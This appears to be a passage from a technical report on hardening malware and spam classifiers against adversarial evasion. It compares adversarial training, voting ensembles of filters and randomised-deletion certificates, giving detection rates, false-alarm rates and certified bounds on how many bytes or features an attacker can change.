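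The choice of simulated attacker matters even when the available changes are the same. McFadden and colleagues compared two white-box attacks that insert pieces of benign code into Android malware, one based on REPLICANT and one devised by Pierazzi and colleagues. Both attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against detectors trained on REPLICANT's output. Detectors trained on the other attack's output were more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. A weak attack solves the inner maximisation of the min-max problem badly, so the detector is never trained on its worst cases. The same problem probably affected the Android detectors that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi evaded with an attack designed for binary features.

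Even the stronger training became less effective when the attacker obtained pieces of code that the defender had not used in training. When McFadden and colleagues routinely updated the hardened detectors with newly labelled apps, the detectors regained their ability to detect new malware but became less robust. An updating process that also accounted for robustness preserved both detection and robustness.

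### Letting several filters vote

Developers who cannot foresee every alteration can combine filters that make different mistakes. Salman and colleagues tried three voting rules, blocking a message if any filter flagged it, if most did, or if all did. Their best combination joined the BERT model trained on two kinds of alteration with two other neural networks that had no adversarial training, fastText and an LSTM.

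| Rule | Ordinary spam caught | Spam with added spaces caught | Spam with look-alike letters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter | 99.7% | 97.2% | 88.6% |
| Most filters | 99.2% | 83.2% | 48.6% |
| All filters | 92.3% | 45.7% | 20.6% |

With the "any filter" rule, the combination caught 88.6% of spam with look-alike letters, compared with 79.7% for the BERT model alone. But every member's false alarms count too, so the FPR was 2.94%. Most of these false alarms came from the LSTM, which had an FPR of 2.90% by itself. But it also caught 72% of the spam with look-alike letters, compared with 33% for fastText. If 5% of messages are spam, the combination's precision is about 64%, compared with 86% for the single BERT model trained on every kind of alteration.

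Adding more filters made this trade-off worse. Three filters trained by the researchers caught 83.4% of the messages with look-alike letters at an FPR of 2.86%. Adding four more of their filters raised the catch rate to 85.0% and the FPR to 11.36%. None of the seven was trained on altered spam. Lowering the threshold of a single filter would also catch more altered spam but cause more false alarms, and Salman and colleagues did not test whether voting catches more at the same FPR.

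For bank alerts and login codes, where blocking a legitimate message does the most harm, they recommend the stricter rules or a group of only three filters. But the stricter rules catch less spam. The table shows that if all three filters have to agree, four out of five messages with look-alike letters get through.

### Guarantees from random deletion

A certificate rules out all attacks that change the input by up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has tried, which none of these results does. Erdemir and colleagues used randomised smoothing with noise suited to measured quantities, but there is also a version for discrete inputs such as bytes and binary features. In the version for bytes, the detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy at random with probability d, classifies what remains of each copy, and flags the file if the share of "malicious" votes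 exceeds a threshold t.

Suppose a malicious file would receive a share s of the votes, and an attacker inserts k bytes. In a given copy, the chance that all k inserted bytes get deleted is dᵏ. Whenever that happens, what remains looks exactly like a random copy of the original file, so it gets a "malicious" vote with probability s. The altered file's share of the votes is therefore at least s × dᵏ, and the file stays flagged as long as

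s × dᵏ > t, or equivalently k < ln(s/t) / ln(1/d)

With d = 0.99, s = 0.99 and a simple majority vote (t = 0.5), the certificate covers any insertion of up to 67 bytes, regardless of where the attacker puts them or how much the attacker knows. Similar arguments give certificates for up to 66 replaced bytes or 389 removed ones. The detector estimates s from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Classifying hundreds or thousands of copies also makes each scan slow.

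Raising t reduces false alarms but also shrinks the certificate. At t = 0.9, the same file is certified only against insertions of up to 9 bytes.

Real attacks are far larger. Adding a single imported function to the 33,334-byte program in the earlier example took about 100 bytes, and the attacks in EXE-Bench changed up to several megabytes. Certifying an insertion of one million bytes by majority vote would require deleting so many bytes that a copy of that program would have an average of 0.02 bytes left.

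The same formula applies to binary features if the detector randomly deletes features that are present. An average Drebin app has 48 features, and deleting each with a probability of 90% leaves about five per copy and certifies up to six additions, again with s = 0.99 and a majority vote. That would cover the median of four flips that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi needed against an undefended network. Covering the 20 additions that Grosse and colleagues allowed would leave only one or two features per copy on average, which is rarely enough to recognise malware. Randomly switching features on as well as off would be even less practical, because switching on 1% of the absent features would add more than 5,000 to an app that has 48.

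A monotone detector is guaranteed to protect against any number of additions, but not against removals. Random deletion protects against additions, removals and substitutions, but only a few of each, so its certificate is most useful where something else already limits the size of the change, such as a short message or a file format with little spare room.
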